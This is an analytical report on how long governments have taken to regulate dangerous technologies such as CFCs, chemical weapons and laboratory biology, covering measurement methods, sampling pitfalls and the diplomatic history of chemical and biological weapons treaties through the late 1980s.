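# Historical lags between dangerous technologies and the rules that governed them

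## What is a governance lag?

Governments mostly write rules for a dangerous technology after someone has shown that it works, and the delay varies widely. Biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube in 1972. By the summer of 1976, less than four years later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, had issued rules that its grant-holders must follow. An outright ban on chemical weapons took far longer. The German army made the first large-scale poison gas attack of the First World War in April 1915, and the treaty that imposed the ban and provided inspectors to check compliance took effect in April 1997, 82 years later.

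A governance lag is the time from the first demonstration of a dangerous technology (the dated public event that showed the dangerous capability works) to a binding rule on it. Both dates are open to argument, especially the end date, because a technology rarely goes from no rules to complete rules in one step. In the comparison above, the four-year lag ends with a condition on American research money, and the 82-year lag ends with a treaty that now covers nearly every country. The length of a lag means very little unless the writer names the rule and says whom it binds.

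### From a warning to a treaty in force

Rules tend to harden in stages. Few technologies go through every stage, and some skip the early ones or take them out of order, but the usual ladder looks like this:

1. A warning. Qualified people state in public that the technology could do grave harm. Nobody has to act on it.
2. A voluntary pause. The people doing the work agree to stop some of it for a while. The pause lasts only as long as they keep agreeing.
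3. A guideline. A professional body, an industry group or a government agency sets out how to do the work safely, with no penalty for ignoring the advice. The first pause or guideline, whichever comes sooner, is the first restraint.
4. A funding condition. A public agency makes compliance a term of its research grants.
5. A statute. A legislature passes a law with penalties attached. Sometimes an agency can get the same result faster by issuing a regulation under a law that already exists.
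6. Treaty signature. Governments sign an agreed text. A signature signals that a state means to join, and in the meantime the state should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's main duties do not apply to it yet.
7. Ratification. Each state formally consents to the treaty, in many countries after a vote in the legislature.
8. Entry into force. The treaty becomes law for the states that have ratified it, usually once their number reaches a threshold in the text. Years can pass between signature and this date.

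A treaty in force may forbid the use of a weapon in war but leave every country free to stockpile it. According to Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, it was first widely recognized that states should limit the spread of a technology in peacetime, and not only its use in war, when nuclear weapons arrived in 1945. A treaty might also ban possession without making anyone responsible for checking compliance. The convention on biological weapons has no monitoring system, while the one on chemical weapons does. Trager attributes this difference to governments having thought chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield. The most complete level of governance is a full regime, which is a treaty or statute in force that covers the main holders of the technology and provides a way to check compliance.

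Early guidelines may matter more than their lack of penalties suggests. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues, using the cases of nuclear power and synthetic biology, that international rules become more binding over time while their content changes little. If that is right, the people who draft an early guideline, at a time when they know least about the technology, are also drafting much of the later binding rule.

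### What "binding" means

A rule counts as binding here if anyone who breaks it faces a legal penalty or loses public funding. The practical effect of either consequence depends on who the offender is.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and most arms treaties let a member leave after giving notice. No police force enforces these treaties, though other governments can respond to a violation by protesting, imposing sanctions or taking the matter to the United Nations Security Council. "Penalty" is therefore a fairly loose word for what a state faces, and states do cheat. Trager cites the Soviet Union's large-scale violation of the biological weapons convention. He thinks the convention still did some good, partly because scientists could not admit to working on such weapons, though he grants that nobody can be sure what governments would have built without it. Treaties also don't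 usually bind individuals such as chemists or factory owners directly, so member states have to pass their own laws to do that.

The rules that matter most to a company are statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under them. A firm that breaks one risks a fine or the loss of its licence, and its managers may risk prison. Most of these laws apply only within the country that passed them, so a competitor in a country without the law can go on selling the same product legally. An industry code of conduct is much less binding, because a firm that abandons one loses some reputation and perhaps its membership of a trade body.

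A grant-holder is a scientist, or more often a university, that accepts research money on certain terms. If it breaks them, the funding agency can suspend or end the grant and may refuse the next application. This can end a university laboratory's work, so funding conditions are stronger than they sound.

A funding condition binds only those who accept the money. A company that pays for experiments from its own revenue can do the forbidden work without breaking any rule, and so can a laboratory funded by private donations or a scientist funded by another government. An agency can extend the condition to all similar work at any institution it funds, but this still leaves out institutions that take none of its money. A funding condition therefore comes close to a general rule when one agency funds nearly everyone in a field, and it covers less of the field as the work spreads to people with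 other sources of money.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

People have long complained that law trails behind technology. The American sociologist William Ogburn tried to make this delay measurable, and in 1922 he named it "cultural lag". He separated material culture, such as factories, machines and raw materials, from the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to it. He thought material conditions usually change first, and a period of maladjustment follows until the rest catches up. He did not present this as a universal law, since people could in principle adapt ahead of a change, but only with a very high degree of planning and prediction.

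Ogburn's main case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was negligent, and the courts accepted defences that made this very hard, such as that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn judged that this law had stopped suiting industrial conditions sometime between 1850 and 1870. He had no accident counts for those years, so he applied the 1913 death rate, about one in a thousand, to the 3.5 million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. That gave an estimate of 3,500 deaths for the year, which he thought enough to justify a new law. State laws that paid injured workers more or less automatically spread only after 1910, and nearly all the heavily industrial states had one by the end of 1915. He put the lag at about half a century.

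Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay, none of which requires technology to change especially fast. Sometimes nobody has yet invented the institution that new conditions require, though that could not explain the accident laws, since Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884. More often, he thought, the invention exists but spreads slowly, and he pointed out that most American state legislatures met only every two years. The people who need the change may be a minority, while society as a whole has to make it and some richer group has to pay. Laws are also several steps removed from the machinery, so its effects reach them late. They are tied to other customs that have not changed, and people come to value established ways of doing things for their own sake.

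Critics objected to the choice of starting date. Claiming that a law is late requires saying when it should have changed, which is partly a political judgement. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the concept drew heavy criticism for its subjectivity but lasted because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides, and it revived briefly when atomic power arrived. Osborne is harsher in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finding the hypothesis unsound both as science and as theory. Its faults, according to Osborne, include selective bias, meaning that someone who looks for lags will find them.

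This objection seems to me largely correct as applied to Ogburn's method.

 

Measuring a governance lag from a technology's first demonstration partly avoids the problem of deciding when a law became necessary, because a test or published experiment has a date. However, a long lag measured this way does not prove that anybody failed, since the harm may have been slow to appear.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) updated the complaint and used the name it now usually has, the "pacing problem". In the chapter on law, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, went beyond Ogburn's description of slow institutions, describing legal institutions as slowing down while technology accelerated (the cost of reading DNA had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade). Legislatures can deal with only a few subjects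 in a session and often wait for a crisis before acting. American agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new regulation in court, which lawyers call the "ossification" of rulemaking. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can take years.

He also blamed legislators for writing laws as if the world would stand still. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that about half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses, yet Congress did not change the law until 1996. A governance lag does not include this kind of delay in updating a rule, because it is measured only until the first binding rule arrives.

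Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, add some causes of governance lag that have more to do with power than procedure: developers know more than the officials who oversee them, companies can outbid governments for talented staff, and interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that suit them.

In his chapter, Marchant cites statistics to show that technology is accelerating, but his evidence that law fails to keep up is mainly expert statements and examples that he himself calls anecdotal. This leaves open whether the pacing problem is real in general. He also accepts that delay can be useful, since a rule that comes too early may lock in a poor technical choice. In 2011 he thought it was premature to regulate nanotechnology.

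### The Collingridge dilemma

Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course cheaply, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out this dilemma in 1980. It differs from the pacing problem, because even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would not know what to forbid. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) nonetheless treats the two as more or less the same. Collingridge also proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite the dilemma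 far more often than they engage with these remedies.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* recasts the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and argues that experience refutes only its most extreme form. A new technology can carry a familiar risk. If a new engine emits a known pollutant, regulators don't have to wait decades to learn its effects. International regulation faces a further obstacle. According to *A theory of international technology regulation*, uncertainty and unequal capacities make it hard for governments to agree on anything ambitious early on, and later they have too much invested in existing arrangements to change them.

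The dilemma also fits some dangerous technologies better than others. It was obvious that poison gas kills, so ignorance explains little of the delay in regulating chemical weapons. But the harm feared from laboratory research has often not happened, and qualified people disagree about how likely it is.

### The six technologies

Two of the six technologies compared here are weapons. The other four are laboratory methods with ordinary uses in research and medicine.

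- Chemical weapons are toxic substances, such as chlorine, mustard gas and nerve agents, that armies or terrorists release to kill or injure people. The fear is of mass casualties, among civilians as well as soldiers.
- Nuclear weapons draw their explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one of them can destroy a city. Besides nuclear war itself, governments fear that more and more states will acquire them.
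- Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that they can copy it inside bacteria. The early fear was that bacteria with genes for a toxin, for drug resistance or from a tumour virus would escape and infect people.
- Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the disputed experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. An accident, or someone who copies the method on purpose, could start a pandemic.
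- DNA synthesis builds DNA from chemicals to match a written sequence, and companies sell the product by mail order. A customer might order the parts of a dangerous virus without ever having had a sample of it.
- CRISPR gene editing uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in a genome. The sharpest worry concerns human embryos, because a child born from an edited embryo could pass any mistake on to later generations.

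## How can a governance lag be dated and measured?

The length of a lag depends on which events mark its start and end. For the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the lag can be about 60 years, 13 years or 2 years, even though historians broadly agree on what happened and when.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors synthesised them as refrigerants in 1928. They improved on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans. Output of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, according to Schummer (2020), *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*.

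In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after they are released. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, the gas that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. It then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can keep destroying ozone for years. This was a prediction, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

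The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in December 1978, and Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon followed. International progress was slower. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) called for a treaty in 1981, but the Vienna Convention, which governments signed in March 1985, only set up a framework for research and later rules. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. *The ozone protection landscape* (Bournay, 2007) describes this "ozone hole" as the point when governments finally saw the need for stronger measures. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which set a binding schedule of production cuts and entered into force on 1 January 1989.

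Subtracting one calendar year from another gives these lags:

| Start | US spray ban (1978) | Montreal Protocol signed (1987) | Montreal Protocol in force (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs synthesised (1928) | 50 | 59 | 61 |
| Molina and Rowland's warning (1974) | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| Ozone-hole paper (1985) | −7 | 2 | 4 |

The minus sign means that the American ban came before anyone had reported the hole. All of these numbers are correct, so a writer can pick whichever supports their view. Someone who thinks governments are too slow can start counting in 1928, while an admirer of the Montreal Protocol can count from the report of the hole to the signing. Schummer, who admires the protocol, counts 14 years from the first scientific paper to the signing and doubts that anyone will match that pace for a long time.

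Several of the dates are also less certain than they look. Schummer traces the first CFC to a Belgian chemist, Frederic Swarts, who made one in 1891 but saw no commercial use for it, so the longest lag could be 98 years. Schummer and the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s* both date the American ban to 1978, but the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories, gives 1977, perhaps because American agencies proposed the ban that year. Scientists saw an early sign of the ozone hole at a symposium in Halkidiki, Greece, in 1984 but, according to *Milestones in the History of Ozone*, a chronology from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, recognised its significance only the next year. *The challenge*, from the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, gives 1985 as the year nations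 ratified the Vienna Convention, but they only signed it then. Signing and ratification are easy to confuse, and with some treaties the mistake would shorten the lag by years.

### Five clocks

No single pair of dates suits every technology, so the six cases use five clocks. The last column shows how they apply to CFCs.

| Clock | In brief | Date for CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A public event shows that the capability works | May 1985: ozone-hole paper (a loose fit) |
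| First warning | Qualified people warn in public of grave harm | 1974: Molina and Rowland |
| First restraint | A non-binding limit | 1979: the European Community's voluntary limit on production |
| First binding rule | A rule backed by a penalty or loss of funding | December 1978: US ban on non-essential sprays |
| Full regime | A rule in force for the main holders, with compliance checks | January 1989: Montreal Protocol |

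A governance lag normally ends with the first binding rule. Some lags are instead measured to a particular treaty, which the text names.

Measuring the lag from a first demonstration works badly for CFCs. Nobody set out to destroy ozone, so no test or experiment showed that it could be done. The nearest equivalent is the ozone-hole paper, but even that reported the loss before scientists had proved its cause. Measured from that paper, the American lag is negative, an odd result for a chemical that had been on sale for half a century. For pollution, the warning is a better starting point, whereas a weapon or laboratory method usually has a dated test or experiment to start from.

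The main reason not to measure every lag from a warning is that warnings are harder to date than demonstrations. Somebody has to decide who was qualified to give the warning and how specific it had to be, and hindsight can make a vague remark look like a prediction. Even for CFCs, where nearly everyone accepts 1974, the European Environment Agency acknowledges that some people think scientists missed important clues earlier. Dating a demonstration takes less judgment, but a laboratory result can be a long way from a usable weapon, so a lag measured from one may include years in which the danger was still remote. Keeping both dates lets a reader check whether a conclusion holds for either starting point.

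The full-regime clock also needs a rule for when to stop, because governments keep amending successful treaties. They have amended the Montreal Protocol repeatedly, and UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* records that the Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of replacement chemicals that warm the climate, entered into force in January 2019. Counting to the latest amendment would put the full regime 45 years after the warning, and the next amendment would lengthen the lag again. The clock therefore stops when the treaty first meets the definition of a full regime. For ozone, 1989 is a reasonable date because the Protocol could not enter into force until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, and members had to report their production figures.

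### Why not start at invention, first use, first harm or wide diffusion?

The most common alternative is to date the lag from invention, which exaggerates its length. CFCs were invented in 1928, but nobody knew until 1974 that they threatened the ozone layer, so no government had been warned. In its conclusions, the European Environment Agency classes this period as "ignorance", meaning that the effect itself was unknown and there was no risk for anyone to estimate. Counting those 46 years as delay blames officials for failing to act on a danger that chemists had not yet discovered. However, *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the agency's cases together, argues that an artificial chemical which persists and spreads everywhere should have worried people from the outset, even without a known mechanism of harm. That is a good argument for testing new chemicals earlier, but it doesn't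 supply a date on which a particular government should have acted.

Dating a lag from first use works well enough for a weapon that an army uses soon after developing it, but poorly for a laboratory method, because the first use is usually an ordinary experiment with no sign of danger and the misuse people fear may never happen.

First harm has the same problem. For some of the six technologies there is no agreed instance of the feared harm, so measuring from first harm would give them no lag at all, however long the rules took. The date can also change as measurements improve. The satellite that measured the ozone layer from 1978 recorded the Antarctic losses for several years, but its operators seem to have taken the low readings for errors. Researchers confirmed a worldwide decline only in 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, using data that showed losses going back to around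 1970. First harm could therefore be dated to 1970, 1985 or 1988.

Wide diffusion means the date when a technology becomes common, which depends on the threshold chosen for "common". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites an estimate by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found an average adoption lag of 44 years across a range of technologies and countries. It also reports that new technologies now reach other countries sooner but may take longer to spread through a country's population. A governance lag measured from wide diffusion would therefore vary with the country and the threshold. This measure would also make slow governments look better, because most of their delay would fall before the start date. Nuclear weapons have never diffused widely, so they would have no start date.

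### Cases that have not finished

Some technologies still have no binding rule of the relevant kind, so their lags have no end date. Leaving them out makes lags look too short, because slow cases are more likely than quick ones to be unfinished when the lags are measured.

In a set of five illustrative cases, four have ended, with lags of 2, 5, 25 and 82 years, and the fifth has been open for 15 years. Dropping the open case gives a median of 15 years, halfway between 5 and 25. Treating it as if it ended today also gives 15, the middle value of 2, 5, 15, 25 and 82. Both shortcuts ignore the fact that the fifth lag is longer than 15 years.

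Statisticians call such a case censored. A standard method for handling it, published by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier in 1958, is used in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. Each time a case gets a rule, the analyst calculates the fraction of cases still under observation that remain without one. Multiplying the fractions up to a given time gives the estimated share of cases still without a rule at that time.

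| Years since start | Open cases under observation | What happens | Estimated share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One gets a rule | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 4 | One gets a rule | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 15 | 3 | The open case drops out of observation | 0.60 |
| 25 | 2 | One gets a rule | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 82 | 1 | The last one gets a rule | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |

The Kaplan–Meier median is the first time at which the share falls to one half or below. Here that is 25 years, when the share drops from 0.60 to 0.30. The open case counts in the first two steps because it survived past years 2 and 5. It then leaves the calculation without counting as a success or a failure.

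So using only the information already available raises the estimate from 15 to 25 years. I would not rely heavily on the 25, though. If the open case got its rule next year, the five lags would be 2, 5, 16, 25 and 82 years, and the median would fall to 16.

The method also assumes that open cases are similar to others that had lasted as long, which is doubtful for technologies. An open case may last far longer than the others, or never end, because a powerful industry is blocking the rule or because the danger turned out to be small and nobody sees a need for one.

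The "Governance Lag Index", which the AI safety project Failure First published on its own website, makes the mistake of dropping open cases. It covers 90 AI failures and vulnerabilities and records when each was first documented, when a non-binding framework acknowledged it, when a legislature passed a binding law and when an agency became able to enforce one. The headline figure is a median of 5.6 years from documentation to enforcement, but it uses only the nine cases that have reached enforcement and leaves out the other 81. With nine-tenths of the cases open, the data may not be enough to establish a median. The index also compares its figure with the one to three years that aviation regulators take to approve a new type of aircraft, which is a different quantity because those regulators already have their laws and staff. The four timestamps are a sensible design, but without independent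 checks of the dates the index is little more than a lead for further research.

### Which cases get counted

The European Environment Agency's collection is the nearest thing to an established cross-technology study. Its editors chose 14 well-known hazards and asked specialists to say when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did or failed to do, what that cost, and what lessons followed. In the asbestos chapter, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. Across the collection, the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it effectively was often many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.

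The asbestos dates look sound, but the collection is a poor basis for estimating how long governments usually take. Its editors wanted hazards whose effects were by then well understood, and every case they included was one that authorities had wrongly treated as harmless. A hazard that a ministry dealt with in 18 months is unlikely to become well known, so it had little chance of being included. Many of the writers had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had led the discovery of the ozone hole. The editors disclose this, and such people know the material best, but a scientist whose warning was ignored may not judge impartially when it became credible.

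The editors also looked for cases in which governments acted on a warning that proved false. They invited industry representatives to suggest some but found none that they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency's second volume, published in 2013, drew on a review of 88 alleged false alarms, which confirmed only four. This is decent evidence that people exaggerate how often regulators overreact, but it doesn't supply the other missing cases, those in which governments promptly heeded a true warning.

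Histories of arms control and technology treaties are prone to the reverse error. People remember the technologies that were eventually regulated, because the treaty makes the story worth telling, so a list that starts from famous treaties omits technologies that were never regulated. A collection of treaties will therefore tend to understate the typical lag, while a collection of scandals will tend to overstate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

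A technology first demonstrated in 2012 cannot yet have a lag longer than 14 years. If someone compares finished cases from the past two decades with those from the early twentieth century, the recent lags will look shorter even if governments have not sped up.

A better study would begin with a list of warnings that experts made in, say, 1970, before anybody knew which would prove right or lead to a rule, and follow each one. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a 2026 paper about AI systems that control robots and other machines, proposes a somewhat similar approach for the future. It would track how late information about deployment reaches officials, how long institutions then take to respond and how long help takes to reach the people affected. The paper leaves the measuring to later pilot projects.

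The six technologies compared here are not a random sample either. They are famous partly because people argued about them, and four come from biology, where the same funding agencies and some of the same precedents recur. Even six independent cases would be too few to estimate an average lag with much precision. If five lags are drawn independently from one distribution, there is a 1/32 chance that all five exceed the true median and a 1/32 chance that all five fall below it. The probability that the median lies between the shortest and longest lag is therefore about 94%. In the illustrative example, a 94% confidence interval would run from 2 years to at least 82. A few cases can still show what delayed a particular rule, and one clear counterexample can disprove a claim that something always happens.

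### Rules on paper

All five clocks record public events, and none of them shows whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. In a passage from *Army of None* included in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that states have routinely broken binding treaties on weapons and have sometimes held back without any formal agreement. He thinks the main restraint is fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. If he is right, the date of a treaty may be a poor guide to when a weapon came under control.

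Some consumers and companies began to give up CFCs before the law required it, but production continued after the rules took effect. Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays before the ban, and American production fell sharply after 1974. DuPont, the main American manufacturer, agreed to phase out production in March 1988, nine months before the Montreal Protocol came into force, according to a chronology from the University at Albany. Production in the United States and Europe did not end until January 1996, 22 years after the warning. Schummer also cites measurements, published in 2018, of rising CFC-11 emissions from eastern Asia since 2012, which would be a clear violation of the treaty.

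This report measures governance lags using the dates of rules rather than the dates when conduct changed. A law's date is usually easy to find, because a government has to publish a law for it to have much effect. Dating changes in conduct might work for CFCs, because anyone with the right instrument can detect the gas in the air. It would be much harder for weapons programmes and laboratory experiments, where people breaking a rule have good reason to hide it. Evidence about compliance is therefore considered separately, case by case.

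## Why did a full ban on chemical weapons take until 1997?

Governments first banned poison gas in July 1899, almost sixteen years before the attack that made it notorious. At a peace conference in The Hague, they agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) titles the text, took effect in September 1900. It applied only to wars between countries that had joined, and it lapsed if a country that had not joined entered the war on either side.

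On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine, and the wind carried the gas into the French trenches. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, so Germany could argue that it had complied because a cylinder is not a projectile. The phrase "sole object" left another gap, since a shell that scattered metal fragments as well as gas had two purposes.

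Better drafting of the declaration would probably not have prevented gas warfare. The Hague rules on land warfare separately forbade poison, and the ICRC's introduction, copied in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, describes the declaration as one application of that older ban. Britain and France soon used gas too, and the main armies later fired huge numbers of gas shells. The declaration provided no inspectors and no penalty, and generals on both sides hoped gas would break the deadlock in the trenches. The declaration stopped binding anyone in that war by 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

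### Ten years to the Geneva Protocol

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, hold or import poison gas from January 1920, but the winners accepted no such limit, and their officers saw little point in one. When Britain raised the matter at the League of Nations in 1920, the League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel, but no crueller than other common ways of fighting soldiers, and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, finds very similar arguments in a subcommittee of the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Its members thought that nobody could stop chemists from discovering new gases, and that industry already used several war gases too widely for governments to restrict their manufacture.

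The American delegation overruled these experts and proposed a ban on all use of gas in war. Five naval powers included the ban in a treaty in February 1922, and the US Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. The treaty never took effect because it needed France's ratification, and France disliked its rules on submarines.

The next attempt came at a conference on the arms trade, which opened in Geneva in May 1925. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while the producers kept theirs, and nobody could draw a clear line between war gases and ordinary industrial chemicals. Most delegates concluded that a trade ban would achieve little without a ban on use. They nearly left the ban on use to a later conference, but Switzerland pressed for immediate action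 and Burton offered the gas article from the failed Washington treaty. The delegates added "bacteriological methods of warfare" at Poland's request and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June, about six weeks after Burton's first proposal.

They could move that fast because they already had a text and it required little of anyone. The Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but left countries free to develop, manufacture and stockpile them. It was also a contract among its members, so, as Zanders explains, a member could use gas against a country that had not joined, and if one side broke the Protocol the other could reply in kind. Many governments stated this in formal reservations. By 1970, 39 of the 85 parties had made reservations, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union (U.S. Department of State, 1970). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American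 arms-control organisation, therefore describes the Protocol as a no-first-use agreement, and notes that it implicitly left out civil wars.

The United States had proposed the Protocol but took almost 50 years to join it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported ratification in 1926, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the Senate never voted. Opponents argued that bans did not work and that a stockpile was the best deterrent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. President Truman withdrew the treaty after the Second World War.

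When President Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate in 1970, his officials maintained that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. Senators disagreed, and the matter stalled again. In December 1974 the Ford administration kept its legal interpretation but renounced, as policy, most wartime uses of tear gas and herbicides. The Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States became a party on 10 April 1975. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* gives this history.

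### Did the Protocol prevent gas warfare in the Second World War?

Germany murdered prisoners with gas on an enormous scale during the Second World War, but it did not use gas as a weapon against the British, American or Soviet armies, and they did not use it against Germany. German chemists had by then developed nerve agents far deadlier than chlorine. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union were all parties to the Geneva Protocol, so the Protocol may seem to have worked.

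Other wars of the period make it doubtful that the Geneva Protocol was what kept Germany and Britain from using gas against each other. Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in October 1935, the month Italy invaded, but Italy still used gas there. Italy had the same legal duty towards Ethiopia as Germany later had towards Britain, but Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the Protocol, used gas in China against forces that also had little means of retaliating. These are only two cases, but both fit Paul Scharre's view that the main restraint is fear of retaliation.

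Legal duty cannot explain American restraint, since the United States had not ratified the Protocol. In June 1943 President Roosevelt promised not to use gas unless an enemy used it first, and threatened to retaliate if one did. He said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, which was close to the Protocol's own wording. Deterrence was probably the main reason for restraint. The Protocol may have helped by giving both sides a simple rule, no gas at all, that each could see the other following. It may also have left armies less prepared to use gas, though that effect is hard to separate from many officers' doubts about the weapon's value.

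### Splitting off biological weapons

In August 1968 the disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda. The following July, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both and warned that a separate one might intensify the chemical arms race. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the resulting biological weapons treaty, the United States replied that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many states kept them to deter an attack or answer one. It argued that those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same, and that biological weapons raised fewer of these problems.

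In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single ban on both chemical and biological weapons in March 1971, and the two governments submitted identical drafts that August. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, less than three years after the British proposal, and it entered into force in March 1975.

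The Biological Weapons Convention bans making, acquiring and keeping biological weapons, but it provides no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members each held a veto. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), non-aligned countries had asked for strict verification, but negotiators put it off because of Cold War tensions. The British draft had included an automatic UN investigation of alleged attacks, but the final text did not. In November 1971 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would try to restore it (Hansard, 1971).

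The omission also reflected doubts about whether inspection could work. Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, told Parliament in 1969 that no inspection in advance could guarantee that nobody was making chemical or biological weapons illicitly (Hansard, 1969). But going without inspection turned out badly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme, which came to light through defectors.

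The split left chemical weapons without a full ban. Article IX of the new convention only committed its members to continue negotiating one in good faith, and they took another 21 years to agree on it.

### What unblocked the talks

The main ideas for a verified ban were available by the 1970s, when a US–Soviet working group discussed controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, an international secretariat, and both routine and challenge inspections, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the two sides could not agree to let inspectors in. In April 1984, Vice President Bush presented an American draft treaty that included on-site inspections. The Soviet government dismissed it immediately, and a Soviet account in the Marxists Internet Archive calls it a ploy to prevent progress. The draft nevertheless became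 the basis of the text that negotiators revised for the next eight years.

By then, Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. Both countries had joined the Protocol, so this clearly violated it, but nobody was responsible for responding to violations. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984, and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. In 1985 a group of exporting countries began to coordinate their export controls through an informal arrangement without legal force, which became known as the Australia Group. Roughly as Burton had proposed in 1925, they restricted what they sold to countries that might turn it into weapons.

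In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed thousands of civilians. The victims were Iraq's own citizens, so a treaty about war between states gave them little or no protection. That September President Reagan called for a conference on chemical weapons, and in January 1989 representatives of 149 states met in Paris and condemned the use of these weapons.

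Halabja added urgency, but the most important concession came seven months earlier. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. In October the Soviet Union showed foreign delegates its chemical weapons site at Shikhany. Henry Allen Holmes, who led the American side in later talks, remembered his Soviet colleagues as surprisingly cooperative, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories.

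The chemical industry had also changed its position. American companies helped to block the Protocol in 1926, when it threatened sales of weapons, but by 1987 senior representatives of major chemical industries supported the new treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the 1980s companies faced growing export controls and the embarrassment of having supplied Iraq, so they may have preferred a treaty with uniform rules. They were still concerned about trade secrets, and in February 1989 American officials held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to find procedures that would protect confidential information and disrupt production as little as possible. Other governments then ran similar trials.

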